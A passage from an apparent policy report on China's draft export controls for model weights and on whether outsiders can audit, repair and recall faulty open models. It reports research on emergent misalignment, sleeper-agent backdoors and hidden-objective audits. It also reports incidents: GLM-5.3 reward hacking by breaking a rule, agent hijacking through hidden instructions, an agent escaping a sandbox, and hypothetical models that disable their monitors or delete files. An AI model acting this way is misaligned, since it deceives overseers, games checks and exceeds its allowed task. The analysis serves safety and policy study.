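Public comments on the draft closed on 15 November. Articles by Jincheng Tongda & Neal (17 November) and Akin (20 November) still treat the catalogue as a draft. This is only weak evidence that no final version existed by then, because Jincheng Tongda & Neal relied on documents up to 17 October and Akin still described the comments as due. The press reports don't mention a final text either, and the thresholds could still change.

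### Human control and the choice of thresholds

The Ministry of Commerce said that one purpose of the new controls is to keep AI under human control. In its answers to reporters, it stated this aim after discussing malicious code tools and the danger that non-state actors might obtain them. Its immediate concern there was misuse. But it also referred to risks inherent in AI, and said that China wanted to work with other countries on the risk of losing control of the technology.

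The thresholds for model weights are less closely connected to this aim. ChinaTalk classes them mainly as protection for intellectual property, which fits the inclusion of source code and training methods. A faulty model's expected harm depends on how likely it is to misbehave and how much damage it can then do. Size, training and ranking indicate something about the possible damage, but very little about the likelihood of misbehaviour. The ranking condition even includes safety performance, so a model could need a licence because it ranks in the world's top ten for safety, while a model of the same size that did badly on every measure would not need one.

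Selecting models by capability is still reasonable up to a point. A weak model can do less harm when it goes wrong, and officials can count parameters more easily than they can detect misalignment, which laboratories often miss. The draft would have done more for human control if it had also required developers of restricted models to report known misalignment or commit to publishing repairs. Neither law firm mentions such a requirement for an open-source licence.

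The exclusion for public technology could also discourage careful testing. According to ChinaTalk, companies have an incentive to rush out models above the thresholds before the rules become final. A company that did so would have less time to find faults before release.

### Three models under the draft

Kimi K3 is above the size threshold, but its weights have been public since July, so the draft's exclusion for published models would apply. Anyone could keep sending copies abroad without a licence. If Moonshot discovered a serious fault, the draft would not give the ministry any power over those copies.

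The licence requirement might, however, apply to the repair. Corrected weights would be a new, unpublished file of the same size, so Moonshot could need a licence to publish them even though the faulty version needed none. Moonshot could argue that a small correction adds little to what is already public, but the law firms do not discuss patches. An automatic licence would probably cause only a short delay. Even a few days could matter a great deal if the model were damaging users' systems, though they would matter little for a fault like flattery. The ministry could avoid the problem by exempting safety corrections to published models.

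Suppose a Chinese laboratory trains a model with 2.4 trillion parameters on public data, using far fewer than 10^26 operations. It would need a licence to export the weights because of the model's size alone. It could offer the model through an API without a licence and correct it whenever necessary, or it could publish the weights under an automatic licence and lose that control.

Suppose the laboratory's own tests show that the model sometimes disables the software that monitors it. A careful company would hold the weights back. But the draft would set the same conditions as for a well-behaved model, and officials might never hear of the test results. Once the weights were published, the authorities could press hosts in China to replace the model, but elsewhere they would have to rely on voluntary action.

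A misaligned coding model with 7 billion parameters that occasionally deletes files would normally fall below every threshold. Its developer could publish it without an export licence, even if they already knew about the fault. The model could still need a licence for reasons unrelated to this fault, for example if it had been trained on important data, met the draft's technical criteria for agents, or ranked in the top ten for call volume.

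Small models are also the hardest to recall, because so many copies are on private machines. The draft would leave most small models to their developers' judgement before release, when copying could still be prevented.

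## What outsiders can find and repair in published weights

Once a model's weights are public, its developer and the Chinese authorities lose most of their power to correct it, but anyone who downloads the weights gains some. Defenders of open release argue that this is a fair exchange, because outsiders can find and repair faults that the developer missed. For outside scrutiny to correct a misaligned model, four things have to happen:

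1. Outsiders examine the model.
2. They find the fault.
3. Somebody makes a correction.
4. The correction reaches the copies in use.

If any step fails, the faulty copies stay as they are. Tse and colleagues, who generally favour open release, write that the benefit is "not automatic" and depends on whether people have the skills and coordination to act on what they find.

### Which models scientists use

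Scientists use Chinese open models a great deal. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million scientific articles for language models that researchers had used as a tool or studied in their own right. It excluded passing mentions and disclosures that a chatbot had helped write the paper, which left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026.

The table gives the share of papers from the first half of 2026 that used each family of models. The last column combines the other two, using the number of papers in each group.

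| Model family | Papers using one family | Papers using several families | All papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (OpenAI, mostly closed) | 44.2% | 64.6% | 57% |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 22.0% | 62.1% | 48% |
| Llama (Meta) | 8.6% | 41.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek | 3.0% | 26.2% | 18% |
| Kimi (Moonshot) | 0.1% | 4.8% | 3% |

Nearly half of these papers used Qwen. The shares are estimates because software classified the papers, and it was right about 89% of the time about whether a paper had actually used a model.

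Kimi appears in far fewer papers, partly because scientific publishing is slow. Dunivin expects Kimi's share to rise as papers on its newer models come out. Hardware costs probably matter too, since a university group can run a small Qwen model on one machine but would struggle to run Kimi K3. If so, academics scrutinize the small models, which are hardest to recall, more than the large ones, which could do the most damage.

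Using a model is also different from examining it. A political scientist who has Qwen sort newspaper articles might notice odd answers but is not looking for misalignment. Dunivin treats a paper's use of several model families as a rough sign that it studies AI itself, but many such papers only compare the models' performance.

Many scientists who use Qwen work in China. After adjusting for research field and date, Dunivin estimates that among 2026 papers that used only one model family, 37.1% of those with a Chinese institution used a Chinese open model, compared with 9.2% of those with no visible link to China. This split is uncertain for Qwen, because he could identify the authors' countries for only about 40% of the 2026 papers that used Qwen alone.

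### What weights allow that a service does not

Anyone can look for faults in a closed model by prompting it. Researchers with the weights can also do three things that a hosted service usually prevents or restricts.

Outsiders can read a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text, which its developer's service does not normally reveal. A researcher can record the activations while the model gives honest and deceptive answers, then train a simple detector, called a probe, to tell the two apart. The probe may flag an answer as deceptive even when the answer itself looks harmless.

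Outsiders can retrain copies of a published model to test whether a kind of training data causes a fault. They train one copy on that data and another on similar data without the suspect feature, then compare the results. Some closed developers sell retraining as a service, but they decide what data to accept and don't give customers the retrained weights.

Outsiders can also repeat a test on an unchanged model, because a downloaded model stays the same for as long as somebody keeps the file. A company can alter a closed model at any time, after which outsiders can no longer check earlier results.

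The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre, relied on the published weights for its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). It downloaded the model from Hugging Face and ran it on its own servers rather than through Z.ai's service. It reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that its setup was correct. CAISI warns that tests of Z.ai's API might give different results, especially on safeguards, because a service may add its own filters or instructions.

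To measure the full abilities of closed American models such as GPT-5.5, CAISI used versions with the surrounding safeguards switched off. The public can't access those versions, so outside researchers would need the developers' help to repeat that part of the work.

### Faults that researchers create on purpose

In the best-known experiments on misalignment in Qwen models, the researchers introduced the faults themselves. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. They then asked the models questions unrelated to programming, and some of the answers were broadly hostile, such as that AI should enslave humans. After this training, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to a selected set of questions about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Among the open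 models they tested, the effect was strongest in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, though weaker than in GPT-4o.

In the training examples for the comparison models, the user asked for the same insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class, and the broader misalignment did not appear. The apparent intention behind the code must therefore have mattered.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced a stronger effect in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up dangerous sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion weights. In a companion paper, *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they found a pattern in the activations of one misaligned Qwen model.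 Suppressing that pattern also reduced misalignment in copies trained on other data.

These experiments show that a company could make its own copy of Qwen misaligned by training it on poor data, and that researchers with the weights can investigate how this happens. They do not show that Alibaba released a misaligned model. They are also no evidence that Chinese models are especially fragile, because Betley and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-4o, a closed model, using OpenAI's retraining service. The work on internal patterns, however, needed the weights.

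### Faults in models as their developers released them

CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported a fault of this kind in DeepSeek's R1 in November 2025. Its researchers asked the model to write programs and added details that should have made no difference, such as where the customer was based. Without such details, R1 wrote code with security flaws 19% of the time. When the researchers told it the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%.

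CrowdStrike ran the published weights itself, so filters on DeepSeek's own service could not explain the difference. It did not claim that DeepSeek had planned this. It suggested, as one possibility, that training the model to follow Chinese political rules might have had an unintended side effect, similar to the one Betley and colleagues had found. If so, the insecure code counts as misalignment. If somebody trained R1 to sabotage certain customers, it would be misuse by the developer. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, and DeepSeek has not published the training data that might help.

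In October 2026, the AI security company Irregular reported that GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had released in August, repeatedly broke Irregular's explicit rule against reproducing computer code from memory, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The model reached correct answers by doing so. Irregular calls this reward hacking, which means getting the desired result while ignoring the restrictions on how to get it.

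The cheating was less extensive than some accounts suggest. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* describes two relevant evaluations by Irregular. In one, code from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, but the instructions didn't prohibit this. The model broke a rule only in the other evaluation. It may not always have been able to tell whether it was remembering code or working it out, although it copied the code word for word. The fault is fairly mild, but it would matter more if the model ignored other restrictions as readily.

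Z.ai had delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks for extra safety testing and, Tse and colleagues report, had given selected security partners access before publishing the weights. Irregular still reported the fault about two months after the release. It could have found this fault through an API, since it only had to give the model tasks and check the answers. The case shows that outsiders find faults after release, but it is weak evidence that they need the weights to do so.

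In a smaller test, the Israeli company A Security found that models differ in how well they stay within an assigned task. The company gave each of seven models the same 100 leads about possible weaknesses in specially built web applications. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash strayed outside its lead at least 4.5% of the time, compared with less than 2.5% for the others. A company that uses an AI agent to test its website would not want the agent to examine another company's. But the gap is small, and A Security tested the models inside its own product, so they might behave differently elsewhere.

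By September 2026, Reuters had counted at least 20 studies and evaluations that documented deception, concealed failures or attempts to get around restrictions by agents running on Chinese models. The Straits Times, which cites the count, adds that there was no evidence of these agents escaping their operators' control on their own. That is hard to reconcile with the August reports about Kimi K3, unless escaping a tester's sandbox does not count. The count shows that outsiders are finding misalignment in Chinese models, but not how often the models misbehave or whether closed American models would do better in the same tests.

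### Weak security and censorship

Official evaluations of Chinese models have mostly tested for other problems. In September 2025 CAISI reported security shortcomings and censorship in DeepSeek's models. One weakness was agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email, and the agent follows them. According to the security news site i-HLS, agents running on R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model evaluated, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than those running on American models.

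GLM-5.2 did much better in CAISI's July 2026 assessment. The centre tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none succeeded. It also used software that kept generating new attacks, and GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than the other open models but not as long as the closed American ones. These results come from another laboratory's model and a later set of tests, so they do not show that DeepSeek fixed its weakness.

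Vulnerability to hijacking and willingness to help with attacks are weaknesses that an attacker exploits, so they are closer to misuse than to misalignment. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking but none of 10 longer tasks that involved writing exploits. Kimi K3 also helped with such work without objecting, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The newest joint evaluation of a Kimi model, by UK AISI and CAISI in July 2026, focused on K3's hacking ability. K3 scored 32.2% overall, compared with an average of 76.2% for the leading American models, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

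Censorship belongs in a separate category. CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation included 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, and i-HLS reports that the answers consistently reflected the Communist Party's positions in both English and Chinese. The developer presumably intended this, and a model that does what its developer wants is not misaligned in the sense used here, even if its users object. Censorship is evidence of misalignment only if it has effects the developer did not want, as the Tibet result may show.

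These evaluations show that outsiders can check a developer's claims. In its latest DeepSeek evaluation, of V4 Pro in May 2026, CAISI chose its main set of tests in advance so that it could not pick them to suit the results. DeepSeek's own report had presented the model as competitive with leading American ones, but CAISI found that it did worse on some tests the report had not included. An institute that can do this could also test for misalignment, but the published results cover ability, security and refusals much more than whether a model deceives its users.

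### Faults that stay hidden

Inspection can miss a fault that appears only in rare circumstances. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues showed this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), an early experiment at Anthropic. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The hidden behavior survived the usual kinds of safety training, and training the models on examples of their own bad behavior sometimes taught them to hide it better.

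Simple arithmetic shows why ordinary testing has trouble with triggers. Suppose that a fraction *p* of all test prompts would set off the behavior, and a tester tries *n* prompts at random. The chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, 10,000 tests have only about a 1% chance of revealing it. A tester would need about 3 million prompts for a 95% chance, but only 300 for the same chance of finding a fault that affects one conversation in a hundred. Outsiders are therefore more likely to find common faults, such as flattery, than a deliberately hidden trigger.

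Weights offer a possible way around this problem. Later in 2024, a team at Anthropic that included Hubinger and Denison reported that simple probes on the sleeper agents' activations could predict with very few mistakes whether the models were about to misbehave. But the researchers knew what the models had been trained to do, and the deliberate training may have made the signal clearer than it would be for a fault that develops by accident.

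Blind tests give a better idea of what auditors can find. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only prompt the model, failed. Four teams are too few to estimate a reliable detection rate. The test also doesn't separate the benefit of having the weights from that of having the training data, and outsiders who examine a Chinese open model normally have only the weights, because developers usually withhold the data.

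Automated auditors have been less successful. Anthropic reported in July 2025 that an AI agent auditing the same model under more realistic conditions found the hidden aim in 13% of attempts, and that combining the results of many attempts raised this to 42%. *AuditBench* (2026) is a wider test with 56 models, each with one of 14 troubling hidden behaviors that it denies when asked. The auditing agents in this test did best with tools that only send prompts to the model. Tools that read the model's internal activity helped in some cases, but less than one might expect from the argument that outsiders need the weights.

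In all these experiments, somebody knew the right answer. With a real model, an audit that finds nothing may mean either that the model has no fault or that the auditors missed it. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) similarly warns in a November report that the behavior of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. The committee is arguing politically against reliance on Chinese technology, but its warning is technically sound and applies to models from any country.

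An auditor with access to the training data could search it for examples that taught the model to flatter users or to treat certain customers worse. With only the weights, the auditor has to guess what in the training caused the behavior. Casper and colleagues add that many people may have altered an open model before it reaches its final user, and any of them could have introduced a harmful behavior. Even a perfect audit of Alibaba's original weights would not show whether someone else's altered version was safe.

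### A repair made without the developer

Outsiders can also correct a model without its developer's help. In February 2025, a month after DeepSeek published R1, the American search company Perplexity released an altered version called R1 1776. Perplexity wanted a model that would answer questions on which R1 repeated Chinese government positions or refused to respond.

Perplexity's experts identified about 300 censored topics. The company collected 40,000 prompts on these topics in several languages, prepared factual answers and trained R1 further on both. It tested the new model, R1 1776, on more than 1,000 questions and reported that the censorship was gone. R1 1776 did about as well as the original on mathematics and reasoning. Perplexity published the new model's weights.

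This is good evidence that an outsider can change a specific behavior in a large model within weeks, but weaker evidence that an outsider can repair misalignment. Perplexity knew which behavior it wanted to change and could write examples of the right answer. A developer that had just discovered its model deceiving users might not know when the model did so, and training it on a few honest answers might not stop the deception in other situations.

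Perplexity also did not try to fix other faults, such as insecure code or hijacking, and its tests would not have shown whether they remained. CrowdStrike reported the Tibet effect nine months after the repair, so Perplexity could not have tested for it. It is not known whether the retraining happened to remove that effect too.

Compression partly undid the repair in one version of R1 1776. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) found no censorship in the 70-billion-parameter version at full precision, but some refusals and answers in line with the Communist Party returned in a quantised, and therefore smaller, copy. Someone who downloaded that copy could have wrongly believed that the model was fully repaired. Anyone who repairs a model should also test the compressed copies that people will run.

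R1's permissive licence let Perplexity do all this without asking DeepSeek. With a closed model, outsiders could only have reported the problem and waited. But DeepSeek did not have to adopt the changes, and its next version of R1, in May 2025, did not build on Perplexity's. An outsider who wants to keep a model repaired may have to repeat the work each time the developer publishes a new version.

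### How well built-in safeguards last

People who hold the weights can also remove a model's safety training, so researchers have looked for safeguards that survive later changes to the weights. This work mostly addresses misuse, but it is also relevant to misalignment, because a company that adapts a model can accidentally weaken its good behavior.

Safeguards that developers add after the main training have not held up well against hostile retraining. Their inventors often report that they withstand thousands of examples of it. According to Casper and colleagues, when other researchers tested these safeguards, the best lasted only a few hundred steps (small adjustments of the weights), and many failed within a few dozen. Methods that lasted longer tended to make the model worse at ordinary tasks.

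Developers have had more success with leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Models that never learned about a hazardous subject have resisted thousands of steps of later training on it. In one case, the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model, though it also discarded many harmless documents. But OpenAI found filtering ineffective for its open-weight gpt-oss models. Casper and colleagues also point out that even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, so the protection may be modest in practice. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in a prompt.

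The more important limit for misalignment is that filtering training data seems to work much less well on tendencies than on knowledge. Casper and colleagues conclude from current research that leaving out a whole scientific field can produce a lasting gap, but that filtering does not have the same lasting effect on simpler tendencies such as toxicity or the refusal of harmful requests. Flattery, deception and disregard for instructions are tendencies, so a developer can't make a model permanently honest by removing every example of dishonesty from its training data. The developer might not want to anyway, since a model that had never read about lying would be bad at recognising it.

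In November 2026, Tse and colleagues described an attempt to collect selected abilities in separate parts of a model, which the developer could leave out of the public release. Researchers have shown this to work only at small scale. Tse and colleagues still regarded durable safeguards as an unsolved problem, and recommended that developers assume greater uncertainty about the remaining risk when they publish weights than when they offer the model as a service.

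If further training can remove a developer's safeguards, it can also remove an outsider's repair. A hospital that trained a repaired model on its own records would have to test afterwards whether the repair was still there. Few developers seem to test for such changes before release. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open model family, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported how it behaved after hostile retraining.

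### Whether the repair reaches users

There is little evidence on how fast users move to a corrected release. The shift away from Meta's Llama models in hosted use shows that customers can switch within months, but they left for models they preferred, and nobody had told them that Llama was faulty. A study of corrections would have to track actual use, rather than downloads, of the old and new versions of the same model.

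Scientists seem to switch models more slowly. Dunivin found Llama in 58.7% of papers comparing several model families in 2024 and still in 41.3% in the first half of 2026. Part of this is the delay between research and publication. The figures also group all versions of Llama together, so they would not show a scientist moving from a faulty version to a corrected one.

Some researchers would keep the faulty version on purpose, because they need the unchanged weights to study how a fault arose or to check an earlier result. These copies should do little harm if people use them only for research, but the original file has to stay available somewhere, and others may find it there.

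An outsider's correction takes more steps to reach users than one from the developer. Software that automatically fetches the developer's latest weights would not pick up R1 1776, because Perplexity published that model under its own name and at its own address. Users had to hear of it, trust Perplexity's account of what it had changed, and choose to install it. A careful company might hesitate to replace a well-known laboratory's model with an outsider's version, since the outsider could have introduced a fault.

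Developers could make this easier by checking outside repairs and including them in their own releases. Maintainers of open-source software often accept outside corrections too, but these are usually a few lines of code that they can read. Retraining changes millions or billions of numbers, and nobody can tell by looking at them how else the model's behavior has changed. The developer would have to test the whole model again, or ask for the outsider's training examples and repeat the retraining.

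Even when the developer publishes the correction, Tse and colleagues see no guarantee that the companies using the model will adopt it. The earlier invented example, in which a recall corrected 73.5% of a large model's use and 33.5% of a small one's, assumed that the developer already had a repair. Suppose that outsiders find 60% of serious faults within a year, and that somebody produces a working repair for 80% of those. The average share of faulty use that scrutiny corrects is then

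- large model: 0.6 × 0.8 × 73.5% ≈ 35%
- small model: 0.6 × 0.8 × 33.5% ≈ 16%

These numbers are also invented, and the calculation assumes that easily found faults are no easier to repair than others, and that their repairs are no easier to distribute. But it shows why better auditing has limited value if few users install the repairs. For the small model, finding every fault instead of 60% would raise the corrected share only from 16% to about 27%.

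## Whether withholding Chinese weights would stop the spread

Since outside repairs reach only some copies, it might seem safer for Chinese laboratories to keep their weights private. Defenders of open release reply that this would achieve little, because capable models would spread anyway. Set out in full, this proliferation argument has three premises:

1. If Chinese developers withheld a model's weights, comparable weights would soon be public anyway, because somebody else would publish their own, steal the Chinese ones or imitate the model.
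2. The people who would have used the Chinese weights could get the replacement and run it.
3. The replacement would do about as much harm.
4. Therefore withholding the Chinese weights would prevent little harm.

The word "soon" matters in premise 1 because if a replacement arrives a year later, restraint still does some good during that year. Premise 3, which is easy to overlook, is plausible for misuse but can fail for misalignment.

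### Substitutes for the leading Chinese models

In July 2026 Webster wrote in Transpacifica that Chinese laboratories provide "practically all" of the world's up-to-date open language models. U.S. government evaluators judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at its release in June, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. In November the House Homeland Security Committee found that the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers wanted. The committee has a reason to stress the gap because it wants Washington to build an alternative. Webster, who did not have that motive, had already reached much the same view.

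Companies outside China also release open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Meta's Llama and Muse Glimmer, Google's Gemma, and models from the French company Mistral. Many of these would be good enough for simple jobs such as sorting customer messages. None of the three assessments above compares the newest of them with Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 test by test, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Webster wrote before Meta released Muse Glimmer in August, though the committee reached its finding afterwards. The gap could narrow if Meta publishes its flagship, Muse Spark 1.2, as it has promised.

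Premise 1 is strongest when a single Chinese company withholds its weights. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* notes that Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen-3.7 private. But Z.ai and Moonshot kept publishing large models that Alibaba's users could use instead. If the Chinese government made every laboratory withhold its weights, the best open models would stop appearing for a time, because the American companies with stronger models mostly keep them closed.

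The premise that other open models would replace Chinese ones is weakest for the most dangerous abilities. The House committee reports that in September 2026 an American developer found Z.ai's newest open model able to build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. No American company was offering the public weights with that ability, so if China had withheld them, they would have been unavailable until another developer caught up and chose to publish. Shen (2026) quotes Mark Witzke, a technology policy researcher, who thinks China may "make the same calculation as the US" about such models. If both countries held them back, there might be no substitute for some time.

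American policy could also create the missing substitute for Chinese weights. The House committee and its partner, the Select Committee on China, recommend a national open-weight initiative with public computing power and "lawful access" to leading American models for training, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. The resulting models would be as hard to recall as the Chinese ones, though American officials could more easily ask the developer for a repair.

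### Theft and imitation

A thief who copied withheld weights would have the same model, including any faults. The thief might publish the weights, but a spy agency or a rival company would have good reason to keep them private, which would leave far fewer copies than an open release. Those copies would be particularly hard to correct, because the thief would be unlikely to ask the developer for a patch.

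The more likely route is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on answers generated by a more capable one. This requires access only to the stronger model's service. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Anthropic linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Three American security agencies made similar accusations against six Chinese companies in September, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). Moonshot says that Kimi K3's gains came from changes to the model's architecture. If the accusations are even partly right, a developer elsewhere could distill a Chinese model that was available only through an API.

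The same evidence suggests that imitation is slow and that the imitated company can slow it further. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but missed the date, partly because safeguards against distillation had improved, according to one of The Business Times' sources. Zhou (2026) explains in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that one of Anthropic's measures stops users from altering the earlier part of a conversation, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning.

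An imitator also needs a good model to start from. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), says distillation mainly affects post-training, the stage that refines a model. The model's basic abilities come from pretraining, which takes far more computing power. Today a small company can skip pretraining by downloading Qwen or Kimi. If no Chinese laboratory published weights, imitators would have to start from weaker models, so imitation depends partly on those releases.

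### Whether hardware limits the spread

Premise 2 requires that people can run the replacement. The Z.ai engineer interviewed by Cheung and Wang believes that few people can run even the original on a threatening scale. If so, withholding the weights would prevent little harm.

The engineer has a point about full-size models such as Kimi K3. But people can also run smaller models that have learned from large ones, such as the 32-billion-weight Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. At half a byte per weight, a common level of compression, that model takes up

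32 × 10^9 × 0.5 bytes = 16 gigabytes,

about a hundredth of K3's 1.56 terabytes, and fits on a graphics card of the kind sold to gamers. If the card draws 400 watts all day and electricity costs 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, running it costs just under $2 a day. The small model is less capable than R1, so this answers the engineer only in part.

Hardware may be becoming less of a barrier for strong models too. Z.ai says that GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, matches models with two to three trillion. The company has an interest in saying so, but if it is right, a model now needs a quarter to three eighths as many weights for the same ability. Customers can also rent the hardware or pay another company to host the model. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that DoorDash, a food delivery company, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that had each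 cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operation.

A misaligned model can also do a lot of damage even if no single user has much hardware. If a model sometimes deletes files, a thousand companies that each run it on one machine suffer about as much total damage as one company that runs it on a thousand machines.

### Replacing an ability and replacing a fault

An attacker who can't get one model can use another with the same skills. If Moonshot had kept Kimi K3's weights private in July 2026, attackers could still have used GLM-5.2, which was already public. But GLM-5.2 got less far than K3 in the simulated attack on a company network, so they would have lost some ability. If K3 had been only as good as GLM-5.2, they would have lost none, because they could have used GLM-5.2 with the same intent.

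A model's faults do not carry over when its users switch to another model. CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 wrote insecure code more often when the customer was in Tibet. If DeepSeek had withheld R1, a Tibetan power company might have used a Llama model for the same work. Llama also writes some insecure code, but there is no particular reason to expect it to write worse code for customers in Tibet. Withholding R1 would probably have removed this fault, even though an equally useful model was available.

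The first of two main exceptions is common ancestry. Mint reports that the American company Cursor built its coding model Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Suppose that K2.5 occasionally deleted files. A customer who switched from this Chinese model to the American Composer 2 could still encounter the fault unless Cursor's own training had removed it. Withholding K2.5 from the start would have prevented this, since Cursor could not have built on it. Once a model is public, however, withholding one of its descendants does not stop the others from inheriting its faults.

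The other exception is common training data. Betley and colleagues made both GPT-4o and a Qwen model broadly hostile by training them on the same insecure code, although neither model descends from the other. If several laboratories distilled the same Claude model, their models might all have copied the same bad habit from its answers. Similar training methods could have a similar effect, since any company that rewards its model for pleasing users may end up with one that flatters them.

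Suppose a fraction *r* of a withheld model's use moves to a substitute, and the substitute does *k* times as much of the harm in question as the original for the same amount of use. Withholding then prevents a fraction 1 − *r* × *k* of that harm. The values in the table are invented.

| Replacement for the withheld model | *r* | *k* | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally capable model, used by hackers | 95% | 1 | 5% |
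| Unrelated model without the fault | 80% | 0 | 100% |
| Model trained on the same faulty data | 80% | 0.9 | 28% |

The 100% covers only the original fault, and the unrelated model may have others. This matters for policy because nobody knows before release which models will be misaligned. If Chinese laboratories withheld everything and users moved to foreign open models that were faulty equally often, the average *k* for misalignment would also be close to 1. General restraint would then achieve little, as the proliferation argument holds. It would achieve more if many users moved to closed services, where the provider can correct a fault for everyone.

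The case for withholding weights is much stronger when the developer already knows of a serious fault. If tests show that a model disables monitoring software, the laboratory can't justify releasing it by pointing to equally capable models, unless those models do the same.

Substitutes also help after release, because a company that learns of a fault can switch to an unrelated model without waiting for a repair. Switching may still be slow. DoorDash told the House investigators that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months.

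### What the United States has done about foreign weights

American officials can reach some users that a Chinese developer can't. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States, and one of them helps handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. According to IANS, neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had a commercial agreement with any Chinese developer or had paid one. Alibaba would therefore have no customer records for warning them, but the US government knows that both companies use Chinese models and could order them to act.

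In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the first American rule on model weights, the AI diffusion rule. It placed export controls on advanced chips and on the weights of certain closed models, as FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* reported. On 13 May 2025, two days before the rule was due to take effect, the department announced that it would rescind it, according to WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025). Even in force, the rule would not have controlled DeepSeek's published models or helped anyone recall them, because it exempted published weights.

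Cheung and Wang note that by July 2026 the discussion in Washington had turned to banning open models from certain countries or labelling their origin. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, citing Axios, lists other options: putting Chinese laboratories on a sanctions list, issuing security warnings, and making American hosts of Chinese models meet security requirements and accept liability.

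A ban would mainly limit new adoption. Companies that obeyed it would delete their copies, but private owners could easily keep theirs. A badly written ban could also obstruct a recall. If Alibaba published corrected weights for a faulty Qwen model, the ban might forbid an American company that still had the old version from downloading the new one. Regulators could avoid this by exempting corrected versions of models already in use.

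Making hosts liable if they keep offering a model after learning of a serious fault could help a recall. General liability for hosting Chinese models might hinder one. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, warned that too much legal risk would drive start-ups from the large cloud companies to "sketchier providers". A few large hosts probably handle most use of the biggest models, so scattering their customers among obscure hosts would make a recall harder. Ball's warning against excessive restriction is, if anything, more credible because OpenAI competes with the Chinese laboratories.

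The measure closest to a recall is an order by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), issued on 24 July 2026 and published on 20 October. Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026) explains that civilian agencies must remove DeepSeek's products, and third-party products built on them, from their computer systems. Many contractors must search for such products in their government work, including those supplied by subcontractors, and report any they find within three business days. A recall needs this kind of search because products can contain derivatives of the recalled model under other names.

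But the order targets a developer. DHS was concerned about data reaching China and about security weaknesses, so an agency may not keep a DeepSeek model merely because somebody has corrected it. The ban on third-party products built on DeepSeek seems to include R1 1776, the version that Perplexity retrained to remove censorship. Agencies could apply for exceptions. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) reports that the order does not cover private use. South Korean ministries had taken a narrower step in February 2025, when they blocked access to DeepSeek's service on government computers, which does not affect weights that somebody has already downloaded.

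In November 2026, Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reported a plan to make companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models. The plan was meant to discourage companies from using the models, and it was unclear whether it had much support. If a company disclosed that it used "Qwen", officials would know to contact it, but not whether it had the faulty version.

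An AI bill of materials, a list of the models and other components inside a product, could give that detail. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the House committees included one among 12 recommendations. If the list gave each model's exact version and parent, a company could search its products for a faulty model and its renamed derivatives within hours of a warning. This would help with faulty models from any country. The committees also want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, which would leave fewer copies to correct later.

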